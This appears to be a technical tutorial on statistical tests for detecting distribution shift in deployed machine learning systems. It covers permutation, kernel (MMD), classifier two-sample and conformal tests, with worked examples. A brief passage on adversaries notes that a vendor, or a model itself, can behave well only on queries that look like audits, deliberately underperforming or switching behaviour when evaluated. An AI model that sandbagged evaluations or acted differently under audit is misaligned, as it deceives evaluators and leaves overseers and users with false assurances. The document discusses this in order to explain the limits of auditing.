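# Hypothesis testing for machine learning under distribution shift, attack and security threats

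## What a hypothesis test can claim about a machine learning system

A statistical hypothesis test is a rule for deciding, from a sample of data, whether to reject an assumption about how the data arose. The analyst chooses in advance the maximum probability of rejecting the assumption if it is true, commonly 5% or 1%. In machine learning, analysts use these tests to attach an error rate to claims about a system in use, for instance that its inputs no longer resemble its training data, or that a paid interface runs a cheaper model than its seller advertises.

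Hypothesis tests are needed because a trained model gives little sign of trouble by itself. An image classifier returns a label for any image, however unlike its training data, and its measured accuracy holds only for data like those it was measured on. Machine learning systems therefore tend to fail silently, as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) put it in *Failing Loudly*. They proposed using a formal test to compare incoming data with old data.

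### Null, alternative and error rates

Suppose a classifier names the species in photographs from wildlife cameras. Its operator keeps a reference sample of 500 photographs from months when it worked well, and collects a batch of 200 new, unlabeled photographs each morning. The reference photographs are drawn from a distribution P, and the new ones from a distribution Q. A two-sample test tests the null hypothesis P = Q against the alternative P ≠ Q.

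The operator may raise an alarm even though P = Q, and the probability of this is the false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate. The operator may also raise no alarm when P and Q differ. Power is the probability of an alarm under a specified difference, so the same test can almost always detect a broken lens but rarely detect light fog. The operator chooses the bound on the false-alarm rate, usually written α, but not the power, which depends on the shift, the number of photographs and the quantity that the test compares.

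Most tests report a p-value, a number computed from the data. When the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the p-value falls at or below any level α is at most α. Raising an alarm whenever p ≤ 0.05 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

P ≠ Q covers several kinds of distribution shift, and they differ in what happens to the inputs x and the labels y.

- Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs and leaves alone how labels depend on them, so that Q(x, y) = Q(x)P(y | x). Snow falls, and a wolf in snow is still a wolf.
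- Label shift changes the proportions of the classes while each class looks as it did before: Q(x, y) = Q(y)P(x | y). Geese arrive in autumn.
- Concept shift changes P(y | x) itself. Zoologists split one species into two, and the same photograph now has a different correct label.

A test on unlabelled photographs can detect the snow and the geese, but it cannot by itself distinguish the two kinds of shift. It can miss the new taxonomy completely. If the photographs have the same distribution as before, the null hypothesis about inputs is true, and the test will reject it with probability at most α, however many labels are now wrong. Tests on inputs are still common because labels are rarely available after deployment, as Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) point out in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*.

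### The permutation test

The permutation test gives a valid p-value for almost any measure of difference. For example, the operator might record the classifier's confidence in its answer for every photograph and decide, before looking at the data, to compare average confidence.

1. Compute the statistic T, the absolute difference between the mean confidence of the 500 reference photographs and that of the 200 new ones.
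2. Pool the 700 scores, shuffle them, call the first 500 "reference" and the other 200 "new", and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat the shuffle B times, say B = 999.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as T. If that count is b, the p-value is (1 + b) / (B + 1).

With b = 11 the p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012, and an operator working at the 5% level raises the alarm.

This works because of exchangeability, which means that reordering the data points does not change their joint probability. Under the null hypothesis, with independent draws, the 700 photographs all come from one distribution, so the labels "reference" and "new" carry no information about the scores. Suppose a test compares three reference photographs with three new ones, all with different scores, and raises an alarm only if the new ones have the three highest scores. There are 20 ways to pick three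 photographs out of six, and exchangeability makes each set equally likely to have the highest scores, so the false-alarm rate is exactly 1/20, or 5%, although a test this small will have poor power.

The argument for random shuffles is much the same. The real arrangement and its 999 shuffles make 1,000 arrangements, and under exchangeability the real one is equally likely to hold any rank among them. A p-value of 0.05 or less requires the real one to rank in the top 50, which has probability at most 50/1,000. Ties can only raise the p-value. The argument doesn't assume a bell curve or a large sample, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) states the theorem for any function T fixed in advance. The choice of T affects only the test's power. A difference in means will miss a change that doesn't affect the mean, which is one reason to use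 broader statistics such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from average similarities within and between the samples.

The 1 in the formula counts the original arrangement, which is one of the possible permutations. Analysts often leave it out and report b/B because they treat the p-value as a quantity to estimate. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this makes the false-alarm rate (⌊Bα⌋ + 1) / (B + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With 20 shuffles and α = 0.05, the rate is 2/21, nearly double the intended rate. With 1,000 shuffles the excess is tiny for a single test, but an analyst who tests 30,000 genes this way should expect about 30 p-values of exactly zero when no gene differs, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. The same arithmetic applies to a monitoring system that runs one test per feature.

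Restricting the shuffles can also break the guarantee. Ramdas, Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions*, give an example with four independent draws from one distribution, where the test statistic T is the sum of the first two. The analyst allows three arrangements: the original, and two that swap the first pair with the second in different orders. Both swaps produce the same sum, so the p-value is 1/3 whenever the first pair has the larger sum. That happens half the time, but a valid p-value would be 1/3 or less at most a third of the time. To keep the guarantee, the allowed permutations need to form a group, meaning that applying one after another always gives a permutation already in the set. If they don't, the analyst can restore validity by building a randomly chosen permutation into the comparison, a correction that Ramdas and colleagues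 generalise.

### Where exchangeability fails

Exchangeability is weaker than independence. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable, though each card changes the odds for the next. Exchangeability is still a strong assumption about deployed systems. A wildlife camera may take ten frames each time an animal walks past, so 200 photographs show only 20 animals. Shuffling scatters those near-duplicates across both groups, so the differences between the shuffled groups are too small, which makes the p-value too small. The false-alarm rate then exceeds α even if nothing about the wildlife has changed over a year.

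A correct rejection can be useless to the operator when the batch covers only part of what the reference sample covers. Cobb and Van Looveren give the example of a batch of night-time images tested against a reference sample that spans day and night. The distributions differ, but the operator already knows that it is night. Lowering the detector's sensitivity, which they call a common response, also hides the changes that matter. They propose instead to compare distributions conditional on a context, such as the time of day, that the operator allows to vary.

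A permutation test on, for example, the correlation between neighbouring data points is an exact test of exchangeability. But *DOMIC* (2026), a paper on detecting changes in dependence, states that no procedure can certify exchangeability from a single dataset. Any observed sequence could have come from an exchangeable distribution, such as the one that gives equal probability to each of its reorderings. An operator who assumes exchangeability therefore has to rely on knowledge of how the data arrived.

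### What a rejection or a silence leaves open

The permutation test controls false alarms but does not guarantee any level of power, which the operator has to measure or calculate. Rabanser and colleagues measured it in 2018 by simulating shifts on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects). Their best method was to run the images through a classifier, test each output probability separately, and divide α = 0.05 by the number of tests. The detection rates were as follows:

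| Strength of shift | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 82% | 96% | 100% |

Failing to reject is not evidence of no shift unless the test's power is known. With 100 images, this test fails to reject about 86% of the time when a small shift has occurred and about 95% of the time when there is no shift, so a failure to reject hardly separates the two cases. When a large shift has occurred, the test fails to reject only about 18% of the time, so a failure to reject is decent evidence that no such shift took place. These figures are rough because they come from five random splits of the data per setting, but they are precise enough to show this difference.

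Rejection has limits too. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that one batch in 100 has really shifted and that the test has 50% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Among 10,000 batches there will be about 50 true alarms and 495 false ones, so nine alarms in ten are false while the test performs exactly as specified. (Repeated looks at one accumulating sample add a further problem, since the 5% applies to a single planned look.)

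A p-value depends on the sample size as well as the size of the difference, so a tiny p-value does not imply a large difference. Suppose a model's average confidence shifts by a hundredth of a standard deviation. With 100 photographs in each sample, the shift will typically be too small to distinguish from noise. With a million in each, it will be about seven standard errors, giving a p-value of around 10⁻¹². In a permutation test, the p-value also depends on the number of shuffles, B, and cannot fall below 1/(B + 1), however large the shift.

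Rabanser and colleagues compared the sixes in MNIST's official training set with those in its test set and obtained a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, and the test sixes are more open and better centred. Yet a person would barely notice the difference, and the researchers classed the shift as harmless after checking accuracy. An operator who wants to know the size of a shift should estimate it, with an interval around the estimate. Whether the shift is harmful is a separate question that depends on how the classifier handles the changed inputs.

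### Zero failures in n trials

The Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact confidence interval for the rate of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a system fails on a given input. Suppose k failures occur in n independent trials with the same failure rate. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability α/2, and the lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have probability α/2. A one-sided upper bound uses α instead of α/2 in the upper limit. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least 1 − α at any sample size, but this probability is often higher than 1 − α, so the interval can be wider than necessary.

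If a system's failure rate is u, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − u)ⁿ. When n trials produce no failures, setting this probability equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 300 trials without a failure give a bound of about 1%. The approximation is a little high for small n. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports no false admissions among 20 components and an exact bound of 13.9%, where 3/n would give 15%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which concerns false accusations by a detector of machine-written text, calculates that a bound below one in a thousand requires 2,995 trials without a failure. It adds that shared authorship among the audited documents can invalidate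 the bound, and that an auditor who decides when to stop by watching the results needs a different procedure.

This is more useful than reporting "no failures found" because it includes the sample size. Whether it is reassuring depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that safely answers all of 520 harmful prompts, the number in the public benchmark AdvBench. That result is about 14 times less probable if the true harm rate is 1% than if it is 0.5%. It is only 1.3 times less probable at 0.1% than at 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish those two rates. The lower limit is also uninformative when harm is rare. It is zero if the sample contains no harmful output, and *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that raising it above zero takes an exceedingly large sample.

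### Three adversaries

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to defeat the test. Security researchers have to consider attackers who are, and the effect of these attackers depends on what they control.

When an adversary alters the images sent to a classifier, the null hypothesis is false, so the attack threatens the test's power to detect the change rather than its false-alarm guarantee. Rabanser and colleagues included a simple attack that nudges pixels in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Their best detector detected it 43% of the time with 100 images and 90% with 10,000. The attack was designed to fool the classifier, not to evade the test. A test that uses only a summary of each image cannot detect a change that leaves the distribution of summaries the same, and Rabanser and colleagues expressly did not offer their method as a defence against worst-case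 attacks.

An adversary with write access to the reference archive can corrupt the data the test uses. If he adds copies of the photographs he plans to send later, the two samples become more alike and the test loses power. If he replaces archived photographs with odd ones, legitimate batches set off alarms. Those batches are no longer exchangeable with the archive, so the bound on false alarms no longer holds. Statisticians call the replaced fraction contamination.

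An adversary who controls the system being audited can mislead the auditor without tampering with the data or the calculations. A company that sells access to a model sees every query, so it can serve the advertised model to queries that look like an audit and a cheaper one to everybody else. The model may create the same problem even if the company is honest, since, as Kaur notes, models can deliberately underperform on evaluations that they detect. More trials do not help, because they only measure behavior under audit. An auditor who gets 2,995 clean answers can bound the failure rate under audit at one in a thousand, but that bound does not apply to the failure rate for ordinary customers.

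## Kernel and classifier two-sample tests

The permutation test's false-alarm bound holds for any statistic, so the statistic can be chosen for its power. An operator who expects fog can compare the average contrast of the two samples. More often, the operator does not know what will change, and any of a photograph's thousands of pixels might. Kernel and classifier tests suit this situation. A kernel test compares the similarity of data points within each sample with their similarity across samples, and a classifier test trains a model to tell the samples apart.

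### Kernels, mean embeddings and MMD

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that measures the similarity of two data points. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls. A kernel must also be positive definite, meaning that k(x, y) is the inner product of two feature vectors φ(x) and φ(y). For the Gaussian kernel these vectors have infinitely many coordinates, but the calculations use only k.

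The mean embedding of a distribution P is the average feature vector of a draw from P. It is also a function of location, μ_P(t) = E k(X, t), which gives the average similarity between the point t and a random draw X. MMD is the distance between the embeddings of P and Q, and expanding the squared distance gives

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y),

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ are independent draws from Q. If P = Q, the three averages are equal and the expression is zero.

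Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD equivalently as the largest difference between the average of f(X) and the average of f(Y) over all functions f in a certain class of smooth functions. The function that achieves this maximum, called the witness function, is proportional to μ_P(t) − μ_Q(t), so it is positive where P has more mass and negative where Q has more. Gretton and colleagues plot it for a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which a comparison of means or variances could not tell apart. The witness function is negative in the centre and the tails, where the Laplace density is higher, and positive in between.

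### A calculation by hand

With reference points x₁, …, xₘ and new points y₁, …, yₙ, the unbiased estimator of MMD² is

(average of k(xᵢ, xⱼ) over i ≠ j) + (average of k(yᵢ, yⱼ) over i ≠ j) − 2 × (average of k(xᵢ, yⱼ) over all i and j).

The within-sample averages leave out the pairs with i = j, because every point has similarity 1 to itself and those pairs would push the estimate upwards.

Suppose two reference photographs have brightness 2 and 3, and two new ones have brightness 0 and 5. Both samples have mean 2.5. With σ = 1, the reference pair is at distance 1 and has similarity 0.607, while the new pair is at distance 5 and has similarity practically zero. The four cross pairs have distances 2, 3, 3 and 2, with similarities 0.135, 0.011, 0.011 and 0.135, which average 0.073. The estimate is therefore 0.607 + 0 − 2 × 0.073 ≈ 0.460.

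Four points can form two pairs in three ways, and the estimate for each is as follows, with a second bandwidth for comparison:

| Split | σ = 1 | σ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} and {0, 5}, as observed | 0.460 | −0.154 |
| {0, 2} and {3, 5} | −0.044 | 0.436 |
| {0, 3} and {2, 5} | −0.416 | −0.282 |

Some estimates are negative, although a squared distance cannot be, because an unbiased estimator of a quantity that may be zero must sometimes fall below zero. Each split corresponds to two of the six possible assignments of the labels "reference" and "new", so with σ = 1 the permutation p-value is 2/6. This is the smallest p-value the statistic can give with two points per sample, so the example illustrates the arithmetic, but the test cannot reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

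### Why a characteristic kernel misses nothing in principle

Some kernels give an MMD of zero for distributions that differ. For example, the mean embedding of a degree-two polynomial kernel records only the mean and variance. Gretton and colleagues point out that this kernel cannot separate two distributions that share both but have different kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings, so that MMD is zero only when P = Q. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic.

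The proof that MMD is zero only when P = Q is short if the data lie in a closed, bounded region and the kernel is universal, meaning that its function class can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. If MMD is zero, every function g in the class has the same average under P and Q. For any continuous function f and any ε > 0, some g in the class is within ε of f everywhere. Replacing f by g changes each average by at most ε, so the two averages of f differ by at most 2ε. This holds for every ε, so the averages of f are equal. Two distributions that agree on the average of every bounded continuous function are the same, so P = Q.

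This guarantee applies to the distributions themselves, but the operator only has samples from them. Two different distributions can have embeddings so close that no sample of practical size would distinguish them, and the distance between the embeddings depends on the kernel.

### How the bandwidth changes the answer

A common default, the median rule, sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. In the brightness example the six distances are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 5, so σ = 2.5. With this σ, the observed split falls to second place in the table, and the p-value rises from 1/3 to 2/3. The wider kernel gives 0 and 2 a fairly high similarity, and it responds more to differences in location than in spread. The test stops working when σ is extremely small or large. The similarity of any two distinct points goes to 0 as σ shrinks and to 1 as σ grows, and in both cases the estimate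 goes to 0 for every split.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, give an approximation that shows what a good kernel should achieve. With n points in each sample,

power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD² / σ₁ − r / (√n · σ₁) ).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, σ₁ is the standard deviation that determines the estimator's sampling noise when P ≠ Q (not the bandwidth), and r is the threshold that n times the estimate must exceed for the test to reject. The first term is the signal-to-noise ratio, which grows with √n. The second term is the reduction due to the threshold. Under the null hypothesis, n times the estimate converges to a fixed distribution, so r approaches a constant and the second term shrinks as n grows.

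For instance, let MMD²/σ₁ = 0.1 and r/σ₁ = 5. With 25 points per sample, the power is Φ(0.5 − 1), or 31%. It rises to Φ(1 − 0.5), or 69%, with 100 points and to Φ(2 − 0.25), or 96%, with 400.

For large samples, the best kernel is therefore roughly the one that maximises MMD²/σ₁. Doubling this ratio has the same effect on the first term as collecting four times as much data. Maximising MMD alone would be a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies MMD² by 100 without changing the test. The ratio ignores the threshold term, so it is less reliable when samples are small.

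### Learning a kernel on held-out data

The ratio depends on P and Q, so the analyst has to estimate it from data. Choosing the kernel and running the test on the same points would invalidate the p-value unless the analyst chose the kernel again for every shuffle. Liu and colleagues split both samples, pick the kernel that maximises the estimated ratio on one part, and run an ordinary permutation test on the other, so the kernel is fixed before the test begins.

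A Gaussian kernel with a tuned bandwidth still behaves the same way everywhere in the space. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with nine clusters of points whose centres coincide under P and Q. The clusters are round under P but stretched in various directions under Q. A single bandwidth cannot fit all nine. Their deep kernel can adapt to each region, because it compares features that a neural network φ extracts:

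k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) κ(φ(x), φ(y)) + ε] · q(x, y),

where κ and q are Gaussian kernels, κ on the features and q on the raw inputs. The small constant ε keeps the kernel characteristic even if training goes badly and the network maps very different inputs to the same features.

Splitting the data leaves fewer samples for both choosing the kernel and running the test. An operator who trains on half of 200 new photographs has only 100 left for the test, and a shift that appears only in those 100 can't inform the choice of kernel. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on test power that is highest when the number of training points grows roughly as the total number of points raised to the ¾, so the share used for training should fall as data accumulate.

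### Combining several kernels

Aggregated tests avoid splitting the data by using several kernels together. The permutation test can use the largest of several MMD estimates as its statistic, as long as it recomputes the maximum for every shuffle. In the brightness example, the larger of the two estimates is 0.460 for the observed split, 0.436 for the second and −0.282 for the third. The observed split again ranks first, even though one of the two bandwidths was a bad choice. The drawback is a higher threshold, because the maximum over many kernels also tends to be larger under the null hypothesis.

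A plain maximum lets the noisiest kernel dominate, so practical methods weight the kernels first. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines them through a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the variances of the estimates and the correlations between them. Aggregation can only choose among the kernels it is given, and if these are all Gaussian kernels on raw pixels, none will have the flexibility of a deep kernel.

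### The classifier two-sample test

A classifier test turns the comparison into a prediction problem. The analyst labels the reference points 1 and the new points 0, trains a classifier on part of the data, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If P = Q, no classifier can do better than chance. With 100 held-out points from each sample, 113 correct labels out of 200 are enough to reject P = Q at the 5% level.

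Liu and colleagues prove that the classifier two-sample test is an MMD test with an unusual kernel. Let f(x) be the classifier's score, with a positive score meaning "reference", and let k(x, y) = ¼ if both scores are positive and 0 otherwise. The embedding of P is then a single number, ½ Pr(f(X) > 0), and MMD is half the absolute difference between Pr(f(X) > 0) and Pr(f(Y) > 0). Accuracy is ½ Pr(f(X) > 0) + ½ Pr(f(Y) ≤ 0), which equals ½ plus half the same difference without the absolute value, so MMD = |accuracy − ½|.

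The equivalence shows that the accuracy test does not use the classifier's confidence, so a point far from the decision boundary counts the same as one close to it. Using k(x, y) = f(x)f(y) instead retains this information by comparing the two samples' mean scores. A deep kernel is more flexible because training fixes only the features, and the permutation test then finds the best witness function on the held-out data.

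Liu and colleagues compared the methods on several pairs of datasets. The first column below compares images from CIFAR-10's test set with images from CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect an equivalent test set, on which image classifiers score noticeably lower. The second compares MNIST images with the output of a generative model trained to imitate them. The third compares four-dimensional particle-physics data with and without Higgs bosons. The entries are rejection rates at the 5% significance level.

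| Test | CIFAR-10 and 10.1 | MNIST and imitations, 400 of each | Higgs, 3,000 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel, tuned bandwidth | 32% | 36% | 38% |
| Deep kernel | 74% | over 99% | 40% |
| Classifier, accuracy | 45% | 65% | 26% |
| Classifier, mean score | 53% | 71% | 40% |

The learned features make a large difference on images but almost none on the physics data, where the tuned Gaussian kernel is nearly as good. The training objective also matters. Averaged over four datasets, the mean-score test had 66% power when its network minimised the usual classification loss and 70% when it maximised the estimated MMD²/σ₁. The deep kernel did worse than the mean-score test with the classification loss (60%) but better with the MMD²/σ₁ objective (76%).

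Learned tests are particularly vulnerable to the burst photographs described earlier. Suppose the new batch contains a burst of ten frames of one wolf, and a random split puts five in the training set and five in the test set. A classifier can learn to recognise that wolf and that patch of forest, and it will then label the other five frames correctly even if P = Q. The same happens with bursts from the reference period. The operator can reduce the problem by keeping each burst on one side of the split and shuffling whole bursts in the permutation test.

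### When the classifier is weak

When a classifier fails to beat chance, P may equal Q or the classifier may be poor. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2026) makes the second explanation less likely with a three-step test that uses ranks instead of accuracy.

1. Train a classifier to separate the two samples, and keep its score for every held-out point.
2. For each new held-out point, take a fresh set of m reference points and compute the rank of the new point's score among theirs, as a fraction between 0 and 1, with random tie-breaking.
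3. Check whether these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

Each fraction is a conformal p-value, which the next section covers. If P = Q, the new point is equally likely to have any rank, so the fractions are uniform however bad the classifier is. If P ≠ Q, their average tends towards 1 − AUC, where AUC is the probability that a random reference point outscores a random new one.

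Bansal and colleagues show why ranks help with an example of two normal distributions that have standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 0.5. The best boundary between them is at 0.25, which gives an accuracy of 60%. If a badly calibrated classifier puts the boundary at 2.25, accuracy falls to 51%, which leaves an accuracy test almost nothing to detect. But moving the boundary only adds a constant to every score, so the ranks do not change and AUC stays at 64%. Ranks do not help if the classifier has learned nothing relevant. When Bansal and colleagues added a second coordinate, identical in both distributions, and rotated the boundary until the scores depended only on that coordinate, the power of their test fell to 5%, its false-alarm rate.

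They also tested the method on a simulated astronomy problem, in which a generative model reconstructs galaxy images distorted by gravitational lensing. They biased the model by varying amounts and, separately, weakened the classifier by mixing random numbers into its weights. At 70% of the full bias, with a well-trained classifier, the accuracy test detected the problem 76% of the time and the conformal test 98%. At full bias, with 80% random weights, the figures were 40% and 86%. With 95% random weights, they were 6% and 2%, so the conformal test no longer had an advantage. Each figure comes from 50 test sets and could easily be off by several percentage points.

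The comparison somewhat favors the conformal test, which used 50 reference points for every new point. That is reasonable when a simulator can easily generate reference data. An operator with 500 archived photographs would have to use a second version, which ranks all new points against one shared reference set and compares the average rank with its expected value of ½. This version needs no more data than the accuracy test, and it detected the problem 92% and 74% of the time in the same two settings. Its false-alarm bound holds only approximately, for large samples. The operator could get an exact bound by shuffling the labels of the held-out points and recomputing the average rank, because the classifier is already fixed.

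### High dimension and the choice of representation

Kernel tests on raw data lose power as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, and the shift moves one of them by 1. In one dimension, the squared distance between two unshifted points has mean 2 and standard deviation 2.8. The shift adds 1 to the mean when the two points come from different samples. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 dimensions, the mean is 6,144 and the standard deviation is 157, but the shift still adds only 1. In the lensing experiment, an aggregated kernel test, MMD-FUSE, detected the fully biased model in only 28% of runs, while the accuracy test detected it in every run.

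The obvious remedy is to reduce the dimension before testing. Rabanser and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of ways to do this in 2018. They converted the images to one of several representations and then applied a test to the result. The representations included raw pixels, principal components, random projections, the outputs of a classifier trained for the original task, and the outputs of autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image to a short vector, here of 32 numbers. For vectors, they used either a kernel test with the median rule or a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each dimension, with α divided by the number of dimensions. They also tried a classifier two-sample test.

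Their simulated shifts included added noise, rotated and zoomed images, adversarial images, and the removal of examples of one class, at several strengths and affecting 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. These are the average detection rates over all shifts for some of the combinations:

| Representation | Test | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | One per dimension | 36% | 54% | 72% |
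| Raw pixels | Kernel | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Untrained autoencoder | One per dimension | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Untrained autoencoder | Kernel | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier's output probabilities | One per dimension | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's output probabilities | Kernel | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Classifier two-sample test | Binomial | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best-performing method, separate tests on the classifier's output probabilities, is convenient because the operator already has the classifier. Theory supports it for label shift, because a change in class proportions must change the distribution of the classifier's outputs if its confusion matrix is invertible. Surprisingly, it also did best on average over other kinds of shift in the experiments. The kernel test did best with an autoencoder that had random weights, which suggests that much of the benefit came from reducing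 the dimension and little from learning. The classifier two-sample test was weak with 100 images because it used half of them for training.

These results are out of date as an assessment of kernel tests, because every kernel test in the comparison used the median rule, and the deep kernels and most of the aggregated tests came later. The averages also depend on the mix of shifts. With 500 images and medium-strength noise, the kernel test on the untrained autoencoder detected 27% of shifts, while testing the classifier's outputs detected only 13%. With the weakest noise, testing the classifier's outputs detected the shift only 10% of the time even with 10,000 images, presumably because the classifier had learned to give the same answer for slightly noisy images.

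The false-alarm bound of a test on representations also holds for the original images, because equal image distributions imply equal representation distributions. However, its power is not guaranteed to hold for the images, because even a characteristic kernel cannot detect a change that the representation discards.

### Localised and fine-grained changes

MMD averages similarities over whole samples, so it can miss a change confined to a small region. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, build tests on f-divergences instead. An f-divergence is the average over Q of f(p(x)/q(x)), where p and q are the densities of P and Q and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice of f determines which departures from a ratio of 1 get the most weight. Ribero and colleagues estimate the ratio with a kernel method on one part of the data, compute the divergence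 on the other part, and set the threshold with a permutation test.

They focus on the hockey-stick divergence, for which f(t) = max(t − γ, 0). It counts only the regions where P has more than γ times the density of Q. If P puts 3% of its mass in a region where Q puts 1%, and the density ratio is below 2 everywhere else, the divergence at γ = 2 is 0.03 − 2 × 0.01 = 0.01. This is the natural measure for differential privacy, which guarantees that one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. An auditor sets γ to that factor, and a positive divergence means a breach. A permutation test calibrates its threshold against P = Q, but a private system may satisfy the guarantee with P ≠ Q, so the threshold must be chosen with care.

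In their experiments, no single divergence was best in every setting, but at least one did well in most, so they also offer a test that aggregates several divergences and bandwidths. Their power guarantee is for the worst case, and actual power may be much better. Even under the most favourable smoothness assumption they consider, the smallest divergence the test is guaranteed to detect shrinks only as the sixth root of the number of points used to estimate the ratio, so halving it would take 64 times as many points.

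Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, proves a limit on how small a region a test can pick out when it uses moments such as means, covariances and kurtosis. Suppose the data lie between −1 and 1 in each dimension and a change of width ε involves a fraction f of the mass. A test that compares averages of polynomials needs a degree of at least ln(1/f) / (2ε) to detect the change. A change of width 0.1 involving 5% of the mass requires a degree of at least 15, whereas means have degree 1, covariances 2 and kurtosis 4. Reaching the required degree does not guarantee detection. Kaleche also constructs a ring with the same mean, covariance and kurtosis as a filled disc.

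The limit does not apply to MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which is not a polynomial test. Kaleche uses the theory behind it to argue that the best bandwidth should be close to the width of the change, and checks this on text embeddings, the vectors language models use to represent passages. He replaced a small fraction of each window of 200 embeddings with a tight cluster of known radius and tried 24 bandwidths. Over 26 runs, the best bandwidth was typically 1.12 times the radius. The middle half of the runs fell between 1.01 and 1.52 times the radius, and the full range was 0.65 to 4.07. The outliers arose because detection often had two peaks, one near the radius of the cluster and one near the median distance between all points, and in some runs the second was slightly higher.

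Kaleche found no lower limit on the width that could be detected. The rule still held for clusters about a quarter as wide as the typical distance between neighbouring points, the smallest his design could test. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a preprint by one independent researcher who used two collections of text and a few settings. But like the theory of power, it gives a reason to distrust the median rule, which measures the size of the whole cloud of points, not the size of the change. In another of his experiments, with an attack that preserved the mean and covariance, the median rule distinguished attacked windows from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while a bandwidth a quarter as large reached 1.00. An operator who cannot guess the width of the change has good reason to aggregate over bandwidths from the median distance down to a small fraction of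 it.

### Computing cost

MMD compares every point with every other, so its running time grows with the square of the sample size. The wildlife operator's 700 photographs make about 245,000 pairs, which a computer handles easily, and Kaleche's kernel test took about a millisecond per window of 200 points. Two samples of 100,000 make 20 billion pairs, and every shuffle must sum the similarities again. Rabanser and colleagues stopped their kernel tests at 1,000 images for this reason. A classifier test needs only one score per held-out point, so the time its shuffles take grows in proportion to the sample size.

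Gretton and colleagues propose a version of MMD that uses only some of the pairs and runs in linear time. It has less power for a given sample, but when data are plentiful it can match the full version's power with less computation by processing more data. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) instead uses the Nyström method, which approximates the kernel by comparing each point with a small set of landmark points rather than the whole sample.

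## Conformal p-values for individual inputs

A two-sample test gives one answer for a whole batch. If it rejects, the wildlife operator knows that the 200 new photographs differ from the reference sample, but not which ones are strange. A single odd photograph among 200 will also rarely make the test reject. Conformal p-values let the operator test each photograph separately. The null hypothesis for each photograph is that it comes from the same distribution as the reference sample.

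The method starts from an anomaly score s(x), a number that tends to be higher for stranger inputs. It might be one minus the classifier's confidence, or the distance from the photograph's features to those of the nearest training photographs. Such scores have no natural threshold. To turn a score into a p-value, the operator ranks it among the scores of n reference photographs:

p(x) = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1).

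If nine of 500 reference photographs score at least as high as the new one, p = 10/501, or about 0.02.

The p-value is valid by the same ranking argument as in the permutation test. If the new photograph is normal, it is exchangeable with the n reference photographs. The p-value is k/(n + 1) or less only if the new photograph's score is among the k highest of the n + 1 scores, and under exchangeability this has probability at most k/(n + 1).

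As before, a poor score costs only power. But the score has to be a fixed function, which means that the operator must train the detector on photographs other than the n used for ranking. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that some popular detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, break this condition because they do not fix their scoring function after training. (Detectors fitted to the tested data need other methods.)

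### The false-alarm rate for the sample in hand

The bound of α applies to the false-alarm rate averaged over both reference samples and new photographs. The operator will use the same reference sample every morning, so the false-alarm rate for that sample matters more than the average.

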